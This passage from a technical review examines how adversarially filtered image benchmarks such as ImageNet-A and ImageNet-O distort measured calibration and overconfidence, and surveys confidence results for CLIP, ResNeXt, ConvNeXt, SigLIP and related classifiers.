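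It is also doubtful whether ImageNet-C is a shift at all for models pretrained on the open web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, and easily found pictures with the same noise, blur, weather and compression. Training data of this kind therefore already contains these corruptions. This concern applies most directly to CLIP and less to the six networks of 2025, which were trained on no images beyond the full ImageNet.

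Li and colleagues built a replacement for ImageNet-C from distortions that rarely appear on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs or covering it with stickers. Models that scored nearly the same on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C scored very differently on the new set. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a web-trained model loses confidence as readily on a distortion it has never seen as on familiar blur.

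## What choosing images by a model's failures does to measured confidence

Adversarial filtering, unlike corruption, changes which photographs are in the test. This selection alone can make a model look overconfident, even one that was not used in the filtering. The size of the effect depends on how the set was made.

### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They reasoned that removing photographs that are easy for a network would also remove many that it labels by relying on a spurious cue.

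They began by choosing 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is better evidence of a classifier's faults than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They avoided rare classes, classes whose look had changed since 2012 ("iPod"), vague classes ("spiral"), common backdrops ("valley") and classes that often overlap ("pencil sharpener" and "pencil case"). Then they downloaded photographs with matching user labels from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings.

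The team filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. One was trained further on the 200 classes alone, and the other kept its 1,000 outputs, of which the team used only 200. The team removed a photograph if either network labelled any of ten crops correctly or gave the true class a probability above 15%. To keep common confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, from dominating the set, the team kept at most 15 examples of each. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the classes selected clear photographs that showed only one of them. The work took several months and produced 7,500 images.

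For dragonflies, the team downloaded 81,413 images. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the cap on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, and the students chose 80, about one in a thousand of the originals. They could have chosen hundreds more, given time. If a confusion is a pair of true and predicted labels, the ResNet-50 must have given the 1,452 images at least 97 different wrong labels. The mistakes in ImageNet-A are therefore much more varied than those a ResNet-50 makes on dragonflies in general.

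The 15% rule never removes an error in which a network gives a wrong label a probability above 0.85, because less than 0.15 is left for the true label. It can remove less confident errors, such as a crop with 0.45 on the wrong label and 0.40 on the right one. For the two filtering networks, the rule can therefore raise but not lower the share of errors made at a confidence above 0.85.

People can still recognise most of these images. Hendrycks and colleagues put their own graduate students' accuracy at about 90%, roughly what ordinary classifiers reach on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

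### ImageNet-O

The same paper introduced ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 photographs of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Any label a classifier returns for these images is wrong, so it should have low confidence. The team removed the 1,000 classes from the larger ImageNet-22K collection and kept the images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. The students again made the final selection by hand.

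The filter for ImageNet-O selects images on which a ResNet-50 is confident, so that model's high confidence on them is not a finding. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested how well the confidence of 525 classifiers distinguished ImageNet-O images from ordinary ones. ResNet-50 did worst, and many of the others did quite well.

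Some ImageNet-O images contain objects from the 1,000 known classes, even though the benchmark treats every image as unknown. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images and found such an object in 20.2% of those they could decide. Sometimes the same object has a different name in each set of classes, such as "analytical balance" and "scale", and sometimes a known object is in the background. A vision transformer that recognises the object and names it confidently is right, but the benchmark counts its answer as a confident error. A weaker network that misses the object and returns a low confidence gets a better score. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO from 5,879 individually checked images. ImageNet-O is still in use, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes both sets among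 its benchmarks.

ImageNet-A is the more useful set for studying calibration, because every image has a correct label that a model could have given.

### The selection argument

Suppose a model F is perfectly calibrated on the whole pool of downloaded photographs, before any filtering. When its confidence is $c$, it is wrong with probability $1-c$. Keeping only its errors therefore keeps a fraction $1-c$ of the images at each confidence, and F's mean confidence on the images that remain is

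$$E[c \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{E[c(1-c)]}{E[1-c]}$$

where the averages on the right run over the whole pool.

Suppose model F is perfectly calibrated on 1,000 images, with a confidence of 0.95 on half of them and 0.65 on the other half. It makes 25 errors in the first half and 175 in the second. Its mean confidence on these 200 errors is (25 × 0.95 + 175 × 0.65) / 200, or 0.69. Its accuracy on them is zero because only errors were selected, so F appears overconfident by 69 percentage points on this subset despite being perfectly calibrated on the full set.

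The formula can also be written as $\mu - \sigma^2/(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of F's confidence over the pool. Here that is 0.80 − 0.0225/0.20. Mean confidence is lower on the errors than on the pool, and the more F's confidence varies from image to image, the lower it gets. It reaches zero only if F's confidence is always 0 or 1.

Filtering distorts other measures in the same way. With no right answers in any bin, the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the mean confidence. AUROC is undefined because there are no right predictions to rank above the wrong ones. The share of confident errors at a threshold of 0.9 rises from 2.5% of the pool to 12.5% of the filtered set, although F's answers have not changed.

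Psychologists had a similar argument about people, whose overconfidence in general-knowledge experiments grows as the questions get harder. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed a theory in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that predicts when this effect should appear, disappear or reverse. In their account, much depends on how the experimenter selects the questions.

### Models that had no part in the filtering

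Most models that researchers test on ImageNet-A are not the ResNet-50s used to filter it. The selection still affects their results to the extent that they make the same mistakes as those ResNet-50s.

Suppose a second model, G, has a confidence of 0.80 on every image and is right on 80% of the pool, so it is also perfectly calibrated there. If its errors were independent of F's, it would also be right on 80% of the images F gets wrong and would show no gap. If it is right on only 40% of them, it looks 40 points overconfident on the filtered set, entirely because it tends to fail on the same images as F. On the 800 images that F gets right, G is then 90% accurate and 10 points underconfident, which keeps its accuracy on the whole pool at 80%.

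A third model, H, is right and wrong on the same images as G, but its confidence is 0.40 on the images F gets wrong and 0.90 on the rest.

| | Images | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Average overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, whole pool | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| F, its own errors | 200 | 0 | 0.69 | +0.69 |
| G, whole pool | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| G, F's errors | 200 | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.40 |
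| G, the rest | 800 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| H, whole pool | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| H, F's errors | 200 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| H, the rest | 800 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Real networks share many errors with ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it labelled only 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly. DenseNet-121, which has a different convolutional design, did no better. The strict filter probably increases the overlap, since it kept an image only if two networks misclassified it on all ten crops, which excluded most images that were only narrowly misclassified.

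The overlap shrinks as models become more accurate. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and found that the trend bends sharply at ResNet-50. Weaker models scored close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes, while stronger models gained at least 8 points on ImageNet-A for each extra point on ImageNet. On test sets made without filtering, the initial drop in accuracy was smaller, but later models recovered it slowly. They concluded that filtering does not necessarily produce a harder distribution shift.

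The same thing happened with language models. Taori and colleagues cite SWAG, a filtered test of common-sense inference on which the best model at publication scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language test sets with each of 18 models in turn. Scores generally fell for all the models, but most models dropped several places in the ranking when the filter used their own pretrained network. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a set's difficulty with the model that filtered it.

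Their finding also suggests that a vision transformer may look better calibrated than a large ResNet on ImageNet-A partly because it shares fewer errors with a ResNet-50.

### Whether filtered sets say anything about calibration

F and G show huge gaps even though they are not miscalibrated on the pool, so a gap on ImageNet-A alone doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated on photographs of this kind.

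This is correct for the filtering model. F could only have avoided a gap by having no confidence in any of its errors, which calibration does not require. The conclusion is too strong for other models. G and H have the same accuracy on every group of images and both are calibrated on the pool, but only H's confidence falls on the images F gets wrong. This difference is visible on the filtered set but not in the pool average. If many architectures fail on the same photographs and their confidence stays high, they share a weakness that averaging over the pool would hide.

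Whether that weakness matters depends on how G is used. Someone who runs G on photographs like those in the pool can rely on its stated confidence of 0.80. But suppose a wildlife survey labels its photographs with F, has volunteers check the labels, and runs G only on the photographs F got wrong. G will be right 40% of the time at a stated confidence of 0.80. This survey uses G only on the filtered distribution, where G is badly overconfident.

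### Separating selection from overconfidence

The missing measurement is a model's confidence on the photographs before filtering. Researchers could draw a random sample from the downloaded images and have the same students check it under the same rules for clarity and single objects. If G is overconfident on that sample, filtering cannot be the reason. If G is calibrated on that sample, the gap between its confidence and accuracy on the filtered images comes from errors it shares with F.

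ImageNet-A contains only the images that survived filtering, so it can't supply an unfiltered sample from the same sources. Ordinary ImageNet photographs are a poor substitute because they come from other sources. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two image collections by the features a neural network extracts from them. The distance was about 50 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation set, and about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets. That is a large shift, but it combines the change of source with the effect of filtering.

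The formula gives a baseline for the filtering model, F. If F's mean confidence on its errors were 0.80 instead of the 0.69 expected from its confidences on the pool, the extra 11 points would be real overconfidence. The 15% rule and the cap on confusions change the baseline, but a simulation can account for them. It draws a label for each image in the pool at random from F's own probabilities, treats that label as the true one, and applies the filter. F's mean confidence on the images that pass is the value expected if F were calibrated.

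Galil and colleagues used another safeguard in their work on unknown classes. For each classifier, they ranked the classes by its mean confidence on 150 images per class, then tested it on 50 different images from each. A class that ranked high only because of a few odd photographs would not stay high on the new ones. At the hardest level, every classifier was still close to chance at telling unknown classes from known ones, so their confidence there can't be a by-product of picking individual images. (Every one of them labelled more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, which viceroys closely resemble.)

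Comparisons with corrupted images need the same care, since nobody filtered ImageNet-C by a model's errors. A model may be more overconfident on ImageNet-A than on corrupted images that reduce its accuracy just as much, and filtering alone could produce the difference. It would be fairer to compare ImageNet-A with the corrupted images that a ResNet-50 gets wrong.

### Small objects

Many ImageNet-A photographs are hard simply because the object is small. For *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) had ten volunteers draw a box around the object in nearly every image. In about 41% of them, the longer side of the box was at most a quarter of the frame. In 13% it was at most an eighth, or 28 pixels at the usual input size of 224.

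Cropping to the box raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0 to 25.17%. To find out why, Li and colleagues also cropped the images while keeping each object at about its original size, and accuracy was then 16.94%. So roughly two thirds of the gain came from removing the background and the rest from enlarging the object.

ResNet-50 starts at zero accuracy because the filter removed every image it classified correctly, so almost any change to the remaining images would produce part of that gain. The rise in EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 38.09% to 49.29% is better evidence, because this stronger network was not used for the filtering.

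Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, reached a similar result without hand-drawn boxes. They enlarged each image and cropped its centre, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58%. The objects in ImageNet-A are mostly near the middle of the frame. When they restricted the crops to one of nine positions, accuracy was about 25 points higher at the centre than at the worst position, compared with a gap of 1 to 5 points on most other test sets.

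ResNet-50 solved 66.68% of ImageNet-A when an image counted as solved if any of 324 combinations of scale and position gave the right label. This figure means little, because with 200 labels and 324 attempts, guessing a different label each time would solve every image. With the 36 most useful crops, ResNet-50 solved 55.68%, well above the 18% from guessing, although choosing those crops required knowing the right labels.

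Zooming to the centre improved all the networks trained on ImageNet but made CLIP worse. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP already does something like zooming internally and needs some background to recognise an object.

These confident errors still matter, because people do photograph small, distant animals. But a network's confidence may come from something in the picture other than the object. For 100 random ImageNet-A images, Li and colleagues mapped the regions that most influenced a ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50. In about 70% of the images it got wrong, those regions did not overlap the object.

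### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Filtering for images that a model gets wrong concentrates labelling mistakes, because a model that correctly identifies a mislabelled image is scored as wrong. Suppose 100 images in a pool of 10,000 are mislabelled, and the filtering model identifies all 100 correctly. If it is right on 90% of the properly labelled images, the filtered set contains 990 real errors and the 100 mislabelled images, so 9% of its labels are wrong. If it is right on 98%, the set contains 198 real errors, and 34% of the labels are wrong. As the filtering model improves, a larger share of its apparent errors are correct answers, and it may well be confident in them. Phang and colleagues saw something similar in two of their language sets, where stronger filtering models selected questions on which human annotators agreed less.

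Hand selection kept mislabelled and ambiguous images rare in ImageNet-A. The volunteers who drew the bounding boxes discarded 127 of the 7,500 images (1.7%) because they showed objects from several classes or the labelled object was unrecognisable. One image labelled "ambulance" had no ambulance in it, and in another labelled "cucumber", the apparent slices on a person's eyes were eyeshades.

Li and colleagues cropped the images, kept 3,286 that ResNet-50 still misclassified, and showed 600 of them to two trained annotators, who scored 79.5% and 76.7%. Both annotators got the same 47 images wrong, so some of these photographs are clearly difficult for people too. The scores are lower than the students' 90%, but the second round of filtering makes the two results hard to compare.

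Taesiri and colleagues used a stronger filter to build ImageNet-Hard. They started with 13,925 images, drawn from several ImageNet test sets, that a large CLIP model got wrong under all 324 zooms. Through inspection and a study with student annotators, they removed 2,945 images as unusable, wrongly labelled or ambiguous. They estimate that 14.7% of the labels for the remaining 10,980 images are still wrong, so a model that named every object correctly with a confidence of 1 would look about 15 points overconfident.

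### Scoring on 200 labels

ImageNet-A has 200 classes, but most of the classifiers tested on it have 1,000 outputs. According to *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019), the usual practice is to score a model on only those 200 classes, effectively setting the other outputs to zero. This can change both the predicted label and its confidence.

For one photograph of a lynx, Li and colleagues report that the ResNeXt-50 gave "park bench" a probability of 0.728 and "lynx" 0.0007. "Park bench" is not among the 200 classes, so under restricted scoring this confident error disappears and another label takes its place. The new confidence depends on how the researcher drops the other 800 labels. Suppose the 200 classes had a total probability of 0.10, of which the leading one had 0.06. Setting the other outputs to zero after the softmax leaves a confidence of 0.06. Leaving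 their scores out before the softmax rescales the 200 probabilities to sum to 1, and the confidence becomes 0.60. (With CLIP, writing 200 captions instead of 1,000 has this second effect.)

Rescaling can only raise the probability of each remaining label. Removing 800 wrong answers also makes the task easier, so a model's confidence and accuracy change on clean images too. Taori and colleagues therefore compared accuracy against only the ordinary ImageNet images from the same 200 classes. A comparison of confidence also needs that matched set, with the other 800 labels dropped in the same way for both sets of images.

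## How confident large models are on ImageNet-A

A newly trained ResNet-50 labels only 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 6.05% for the deeper ResNet-152 and 22.4% for Res2Net-152, a variant that processes each layer at several scales. DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet with heavy data augmentation, reached 28.2%. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is ten times larger, reached 11.41%, so a better architecture helped more than extra data. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on 80% of ImageNet-A still labeled less than 2% of the remaining images correctly.

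An appendix to the same paper defines two measures of confidence for this test set. The first, RMS calibration error, is similar to expected calibration error (ECE), but it squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the root. It is always at least as large as ECE on the same bins. The second, AURRA, is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, calculated by averaging the accuracies on the most confident 1% of images, the most confident 2%, and so on up to all of them.

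### Networks trained on hashtags

Orhan applied both measures to five ResNeXt-101 networks. One was trained only on ImageNet. Facebook had trained the other four on about a billion Instagram images, with hashtags as labels, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The first two networks in the table have the same architecture and differ only in their training data. The last two columns are calculated from Orhan's accuracies and AURRA values.

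| Network | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error | AURRA | AURRA of a perfect ordering | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32x8d, ImageNet only | 10.2 | 54.5 | 12.3 | 33.5 | 9% |
| 32x8d, hashtags | 45.4 | 26.8 | 66.3 | 81.3 | 58% |
| 32x16d, hashtags | 53.1 | 22.8 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 65% |
| 32x32d, hashtags | 58.1 | 19.0 | 80.2 | 89.6 | 70% |
| 32x48d, hashtags | 61.0 | 17.6 | 82.4 | 91.2 | 71% |

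AURRA needs this adjustment because it rises with accuracy. If confidence carried no information about which answers were right, AURRA would simply equal the accuracy $a$. A perfect ordering, with every right answer ahead of every wrong one, gives

$$a + \int_a^1 \frac{a}{c}\,dc = a\,(1 - \ln a).$$

The last column shows how far each network moves from the first value toward the second. The ImageNet-only network's confidence was almost useless for finding its few correct predictions. The hashtag networks made many more correct predictions and ranked them much better.

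The filtering probably explains part of that contrast. A ResNeXt is similar to the ResNet-50s used to select the images, and the filter removed most of the photographs that such a network labels correctly and confidently. The remaining correct answers are likely to be borderline, which makes them hard to rank above the mistakes.

The calibration errors also limit mean confidence, because average overconfidence cannot exceed the RMS error. Mean confidence is at most 64.7% for the ImageNet-only network and 78.6% for the largest hashtag network. Accuracy rose by 51 points between the two. If the true confidence values are close to these maximums, confidence rose by only about 14 points, and the gap between them narrowed because the larger network got more answers right, even though it was also more confident.

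### Accuracy and calibration improve together

Minderer and colleagues included ImageNet-A in their comparison of 180 models. They applied the softmax only to the scores for its 200 classes, and plotted ECE against classification error before and after fitting a temperature on clean ImageNet. In both cases, models that were better calibrated on clean images and more accurate on ImageNet-A tended to be better calibrated on ImageNet-A. The large vision transformers and MLP-Mixers stayed among the best in both calibration and accuracy.

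Within each model family, expected calibration error (ECE) and classification error were strongly correlated across model sizes and test sets. In some families, such as the hashtag-trained ResNeXts, ECE was roughly proportional to a power of the classification error.

On ImageNet-A, such a law with an exponent of about 1.25 reproduces the RMS errors in Orhan's figures for all four hashtag networks to within 0.7 points. The same curve predicts an RMS error of about 50 for the ImageNet-only network, which is wrong on 89.8% of the images. The measured value was 54.5. This is a long extrapolation from four points, but it suggests that most of the hashtag networks' calibration advantage is what one would expect from their accuracy.

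The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of good uncertainty estimates than it may seem. If several models all had a mean confidence of 0.75 on ImageNet-A, one with 30% accuracy would be overconfident by 45 percentage points and one with 60% accuracy by 15. Calibration would improve with accuracy even though mean confidence was the same for every model. Minderer and colleagues point out that some correlation is also expected because random noise in a model's scores would increase both classification error and calibration error.

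Filtering adds to the effect, because a model that shares fewer errors with ResNet-50 gets higher accuracy and a smaller gap. Small differences in the ImageNet-A results also mean little, because chance adds noticeably to ECE on a test set of this size.

### CLIP depends on its training data

Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, but they tested only two versions, both from OpenAI. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2023) compared 127 ImageNet classifiers with 83 CLIP models, of which 51 were zero-shot and 32 were fine-tuned on ImageNet. The zero-shot models were trained either on OpenAI's own collection, which the paper calls WIT, or on 80 million to 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION, a public collection.

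Tu and colleagues measured the ECE and negative log-likelihood of 127 classifiers on clean ImageNet and six shifted test sets, including ImageNet-A. The classifiers included networks trained only on ImageNet, networks pretrained on larger datasets, and eight networks first trained by comparing unlabeled images.

CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated than the others. Those trained on OpenAI's data mostly fell in a different region of the plots from those trained on LAION, and models trained on different subsets of LAION could have similar accuracy but different calibration. Those trained on only 80 million image-text pairs were much worse calibrated than standard ImageNet classifiers. The good result of 2021 therefore seems to be due more to OpenAI's training data than to CLIP's method.

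In the extended study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) found that curated training datasets improved classification and several other abilities of CLIP vision transformers but not their calibration.

Tu and colleagues found that temperature scaling changed how the models compared. They fitted one temperature per model on half of the ImageNet validation images and kept the other half for testing. After scaling, zero-shot CLIP models had lower calibration error than other models of similar accuracy, including fine-tuned versions of CLIP, on both clean and shifted images. On ImageNet-A, scaling reduced the ECE of the CLIP models but did not clearly improve the other groups.

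Two other papers support the idea that a temperature learned for CLIP also works on other datasets. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Levine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) found that zero-shot CLIP was miscalibrated, but that one learned temperature per CLIP model worked across datasets and captions. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested models on sketches and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. After temperature scaling, the ECE of ImageNet-trained models rose to 0.15 on these sets, while vision-language models stayed well calibrated.

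A zero-shot model may have an advantage here because it never trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. When a fine-tuned network's temperature is fitted on ImageNet's validation images, the correction is based on images like those it trained on. Classifying these images is already a new task for zero-shot CLIP, so its correction may depend less on familiarity with the images. None of these experiments separates this explanation from the possibility that CLIP shares fewer mistakes with ResNet-50.

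### More captions, more confidence

The captions also affect CLIP's confidence. OpenAI's default set has 80 templates per class, such as "a photo of a {}". Tu and colleagues tested five of OpenAI's models with 80, 30, 5 and 1 templates. Accuracy generally fell with fewer templates, but a single template gave a lower calibration error than all 80. The test used a version of ImageNet-V2, a newer test set collected by ImageNet's original procedure, so it doesn't show how captions affect calibration on ImageNet-A.

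CLIP may be more confident with many templates because of how it combines them. The usual method averages the text vectors for a class and rescales the average to length 1. Because the vectors point in slightly different directions, their average is shorter than 1. If the average has a length of 0.9 for every class, rescaling it divides every score by 0.9, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.9 and makes the model more confident. Tu and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, using one template helps mostly by lowering confidence, which a fitted temperature could do without the loss of accuracy.

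### What fine-tuning does to CLIP

The 2023 paper is inconsistent about fine-tuned CLIP. It describes a trade-off between calibration and classification, but reports higher accuracy and lower calibration error after fine-tuning, which would be an improvement in both. "Lower calibration error" is probably a slip for "lower calibration", since only that reading makes it a trade-off. The 2024 study found that fine-tuning raises calibration error. However, some fine-tuned models in the 2023 comparison were better calibrated than their zero-shot originals before temperature scaling.

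In later results, calibration depends on the fine-tuning method. LP-FT trains a new last layer before adjusting the rest of the network, and WiSE-FT averages the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. Tu and colleagues found that temperature scaling restored the calibration of both. FLYP, which continues training with CLIP's original image-text objective, gave higher accuracy but left the model overconfident even after temperature scaling. These findings summarize their calibration tests as a whole and are not measurements on ImageNet-A specifically.

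### Newer supervised models keep a stable ECE

Hekler and colleagues tested their six networks on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and corrupted images. On ImageNet-V2, a mild distribution shift, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for ResNet, Swin and ViT.

The accuracy of all six networks dropped sharply on ImageNet-A. The three older networks became extremely overconfident, and their ECE rose substantially. The ECE of the three newer networks stayed about the same as on clean images, with ConvNeXt's falling slightly.

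The reliability diagrams show that, as on corrupted images, the newer networks' confidence rose only a little relative to their accuracy, and ConvNeXt remained underconfident. This partly rules out a change from underconfidence to equally large overconfidence, which would leave ECE unchanged.

ConvNeXt is the best evidence here that a large pretrained model's confidence can fall roughly as fast as its accuracy on adversarially filtered images. On clean images its ECE was 0.094, nearly all of it from underconfidence. Its ECE on ImageNet-A was slightly lower, so its mean confidence there exceeded its accuracy by less than 9.4 points, if at all. If it was still underconfident on average, the gap between its confidence and accuracy changed by less than 9.4 points while it lost much of its accuracy.

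The result covers one ConvNeXt, and the images may have been easier for it than for the ResNet-50 in the same comparison, because the networks used to select the images had nearly the same design as the ResNet-50. That objection applies less to the ViT, which was pretrained on essentially the same collection as the ConvNeXt and still became extremely overconfident.

### Why the same repair helps CLIP and harms ConvNeXt

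Recalibration on clean images raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the newer networks, ConvNeXt and EVA, on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-V2, it lowered ConvNeXt's ECE but raised EVA's. The ResNet and the ViT improved on both sets, though less on ImageNet-A, and Swin hardly changed.

This seems to conflict with Tu and colleagues' finding that a temperature fitted on ImageNet helps CLIP on ImageNet-A, but the conflict mostly disappears once we know whether a model was overconfident or underconfident to begin with. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared supervised and CLIP-trained versions of ConvNeXt and ViT. It found that the CLIP versions were overconfident, with many high-confidence predictions, while the supervised versions were slightly underconfident. This held on both clean ImageNet and ImageNet-R, although the CLIP models were more accurate on ImageNet-R.

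As on corrupted images, a temperature fitted on clean photographs helps models that start out overconfident and can harm those that start out underconfident.

| Models | Error on clean images | Expected effect of the temperature | ECE on ImageNet-A after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many zero-shot CLIP models | overconfident | lowers confidence | falls |
| ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 | overconfident | lowers confidence | falls, by less than on ImageNet-V2 |
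| Swin-S3-B | no uniform direction | changes little | hardly changes |
| ConvNeXt-B, EVA-S/14 | underconfident | raises confidence | rises |

The 127 ImageNet classifiers probably included models of both kinds. Applying a temperature would help some and harm others, so the lack of clear improvement across the group is unsurprising.

It still doesn't fit well that temperature scaling increases ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-A. If the model is underconfident there, raising its confidence should at first reduce the ECE. For the ECE to end up higher, the temperature must raise confidence well past the point of calibration. That could happen because a single temperature raises the confidence of different predictions by different amounts.

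Suppose a clean image has a probability of 0.77 on the first label and 0.01 on each of 23 others. A temperature of 0.88 raises the first probability by 9 points, to 0.86. On a harder image with 0.40 on the first label and 0.01 on each of 60 others, the same temperature adds 12 points. The difference is in the right direction but looks too small to explain the whole reversal. ConvNeXt may instead be underconfident at some confidence levels and overconfident at others on ImageNet-A, in which case simply calling it underconfident oversimplifies.

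The scoring may also differ. Minderer and colleagues dropped the 800 ImageNet labels that are not in ImageNet-A, but Hekler and colleagues do not describe doing this. The ECE values that Hekler and colleagues report on ImageNet-A are therefore safest to compare with each other.

Even after the harmful recalibration, the newer networks in the study had a lower ECE on ImageNet-A than the older ones. The choice of model therefore affected ECE more than recalibration did.

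### CLIP and objects outside the label list

ImageNet-O tests whether a model's confidence falls when none of the available labels is right. Hendrycks and colleagues ranked its 2,000 images and 10,000 ordinary photographs from 200 ImageNet classes by each model's confidence, treating low confidence as a sign of an unknown object. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score 16.7%, the share of images that show unknown objects. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, ResNet-152 18.0% and DeiT-base 24.8%. DeiT-base was 13 times as accurate as ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, but its score for detecting unknown objects was still much closer to guessing than to perfect.

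Tu and colleagues included ImageNet-O among five tests of this kind. For zero-shot CLIP, they compared each image with the captions for the ImageNet classes and used the highest resulting probability as the model's confidence. They measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a known object gets higher confidence than an unknown one. They also measured the share of unknown objects that pass a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of known ones.

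CLIP was competitive with the other models on ImageNet-O. Among CLIP models trained on data from the same source, those that were more accurate on ImageNet were better at detecting unknown objects. Models trained on OpenAI's data beat equally accurate models trained on LAION in three of the five tests. The *Supplementary for A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2023) reports the same general pattern on NINCO, the individually checked replacement for ImageNet-O.

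Fine-tuning on ImageNet alone sometimes made CLIP worse at detecting unfamiliar objects. Adding an intermediate round of fine-tuning on ImageNet-12k, a subset of the full ImageNet with about 12,000 classes, improved detection on all five tests, though it did not improve accuracy. It did not similarly improve calibration, so a model can get better at recognising unfamiliar objects without its confidence becoming a better estimate of its accuracy on familiar classes.

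### The models of 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues evaluated 22 vision-language models in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*. The models included OpenAI's CLIP, versions of CLIP trained to resist tiny malicious changes to pixels, and Google's newer SigLIP 2 family. The image tests included ImageNet-A, as well as photographs of objects with misleading words attached and generated pictures of animals. For the generated pictures, an algorithm repeatedly altered the prompt until the results often fooled a classifier. One such prompt was "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day".

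SigLIP 2 was the most accurate in nearly every test. The CLIP models hardened against artificial pixel changes reached only 34.17% on ImageNet-A, less than ordinary CLIP, so the hardening did not make them more accurate on difficult photographs. Ordinary CLIP did worst on the generated animal images, where it chose the correct answer from ten options 38.25% of the time.

Jia and colleagues also looked for what caused the mistakes. When a photograph contained misleading words, particular parts of CLIP's image encoder responded strongly to the text, and disabling just one of them could change accuracy by more than 15 points. They found no consistent pattern like this for ImageNet-A. In cluttered ImageNet-A scenes, heat maps of the influential regions were diffuse for CLIP but stayed closer to the object for SigLIP 2. They mention overly confident predictions on images with misleading words,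 but they report only accuracy for classification.

More accurate models in this family are not always better calibrated. Tu and colleagues (2024) found that the original SigLIP was more robust than comparable models but poorly calibrated. Its training may be part of the reason. SigLIP learns to judge separately whether each image and caption match, using a scale and an offset suited to these yes-or-no decisions. A softmax over 1,000 captions cancels the offset and applies the scale to a task it was not tuned for. If this mismatch is the main problem, a fitted temperature should correct much of it, and the same may be true of SigLIP 2.

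None of these calibration studies covers SigLIP 2, DINOv3 (Meta's image encoder trained without labels), Perception Encoder (another Meta model, trained on images and text) or multimodal chat models. Jia and colleagues tested PaliGemma 2 and BLIP-2, two families of models that combine an image encoder with a language model, on questions about ImageNet-A photographs, but again they scored only the answers. Such models write their answers as text and give no ready-made probability for each of the 200 labels, so researchers would have to define confidence before measuring it.

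### Whether the remaining errors are confident ones

An average gap does not show how many errors a model makes with high confidence. The papers by Minderer, Tu, Hekler, Jia and their respective colleagues do not report the share of ImageNet-A images that a model gets wrong at a confidence of, say, 0.9 or more. Tu and colleagues list detecting misclassified images as future work.

ECE does set a ceiling on that share. Let $q$ be the share of images on which confidence is at least $t$, and $e$ the share that are confident errors. Accuracy in the confident group is $1 - e/q$ and mean confidence is at least $t$, so this group alone contributes at least $e - q(1-t)$ to the ECE. Apart from small effects where a bin straddles the threshold, it follows that

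$$e \le \mathrm{ECE} + q\,(1-t).$$

At a confidence threshold of 0.9, ConvNeXt's ECE of just under 0.094 on ImageNet-A means that confident errors can make up less than 20% of the images. For the largest hashtag-trained ResNeXt, the RMS calibration error of 17.6 points limits them to about 28% of the images. That model misclassifies 39% of the images, so the share of its errors that are confident could be anywhere from almost none to about 70%. For the ImageNet-only ResNeXt, confident errors could make up as much as about 65% of all images.

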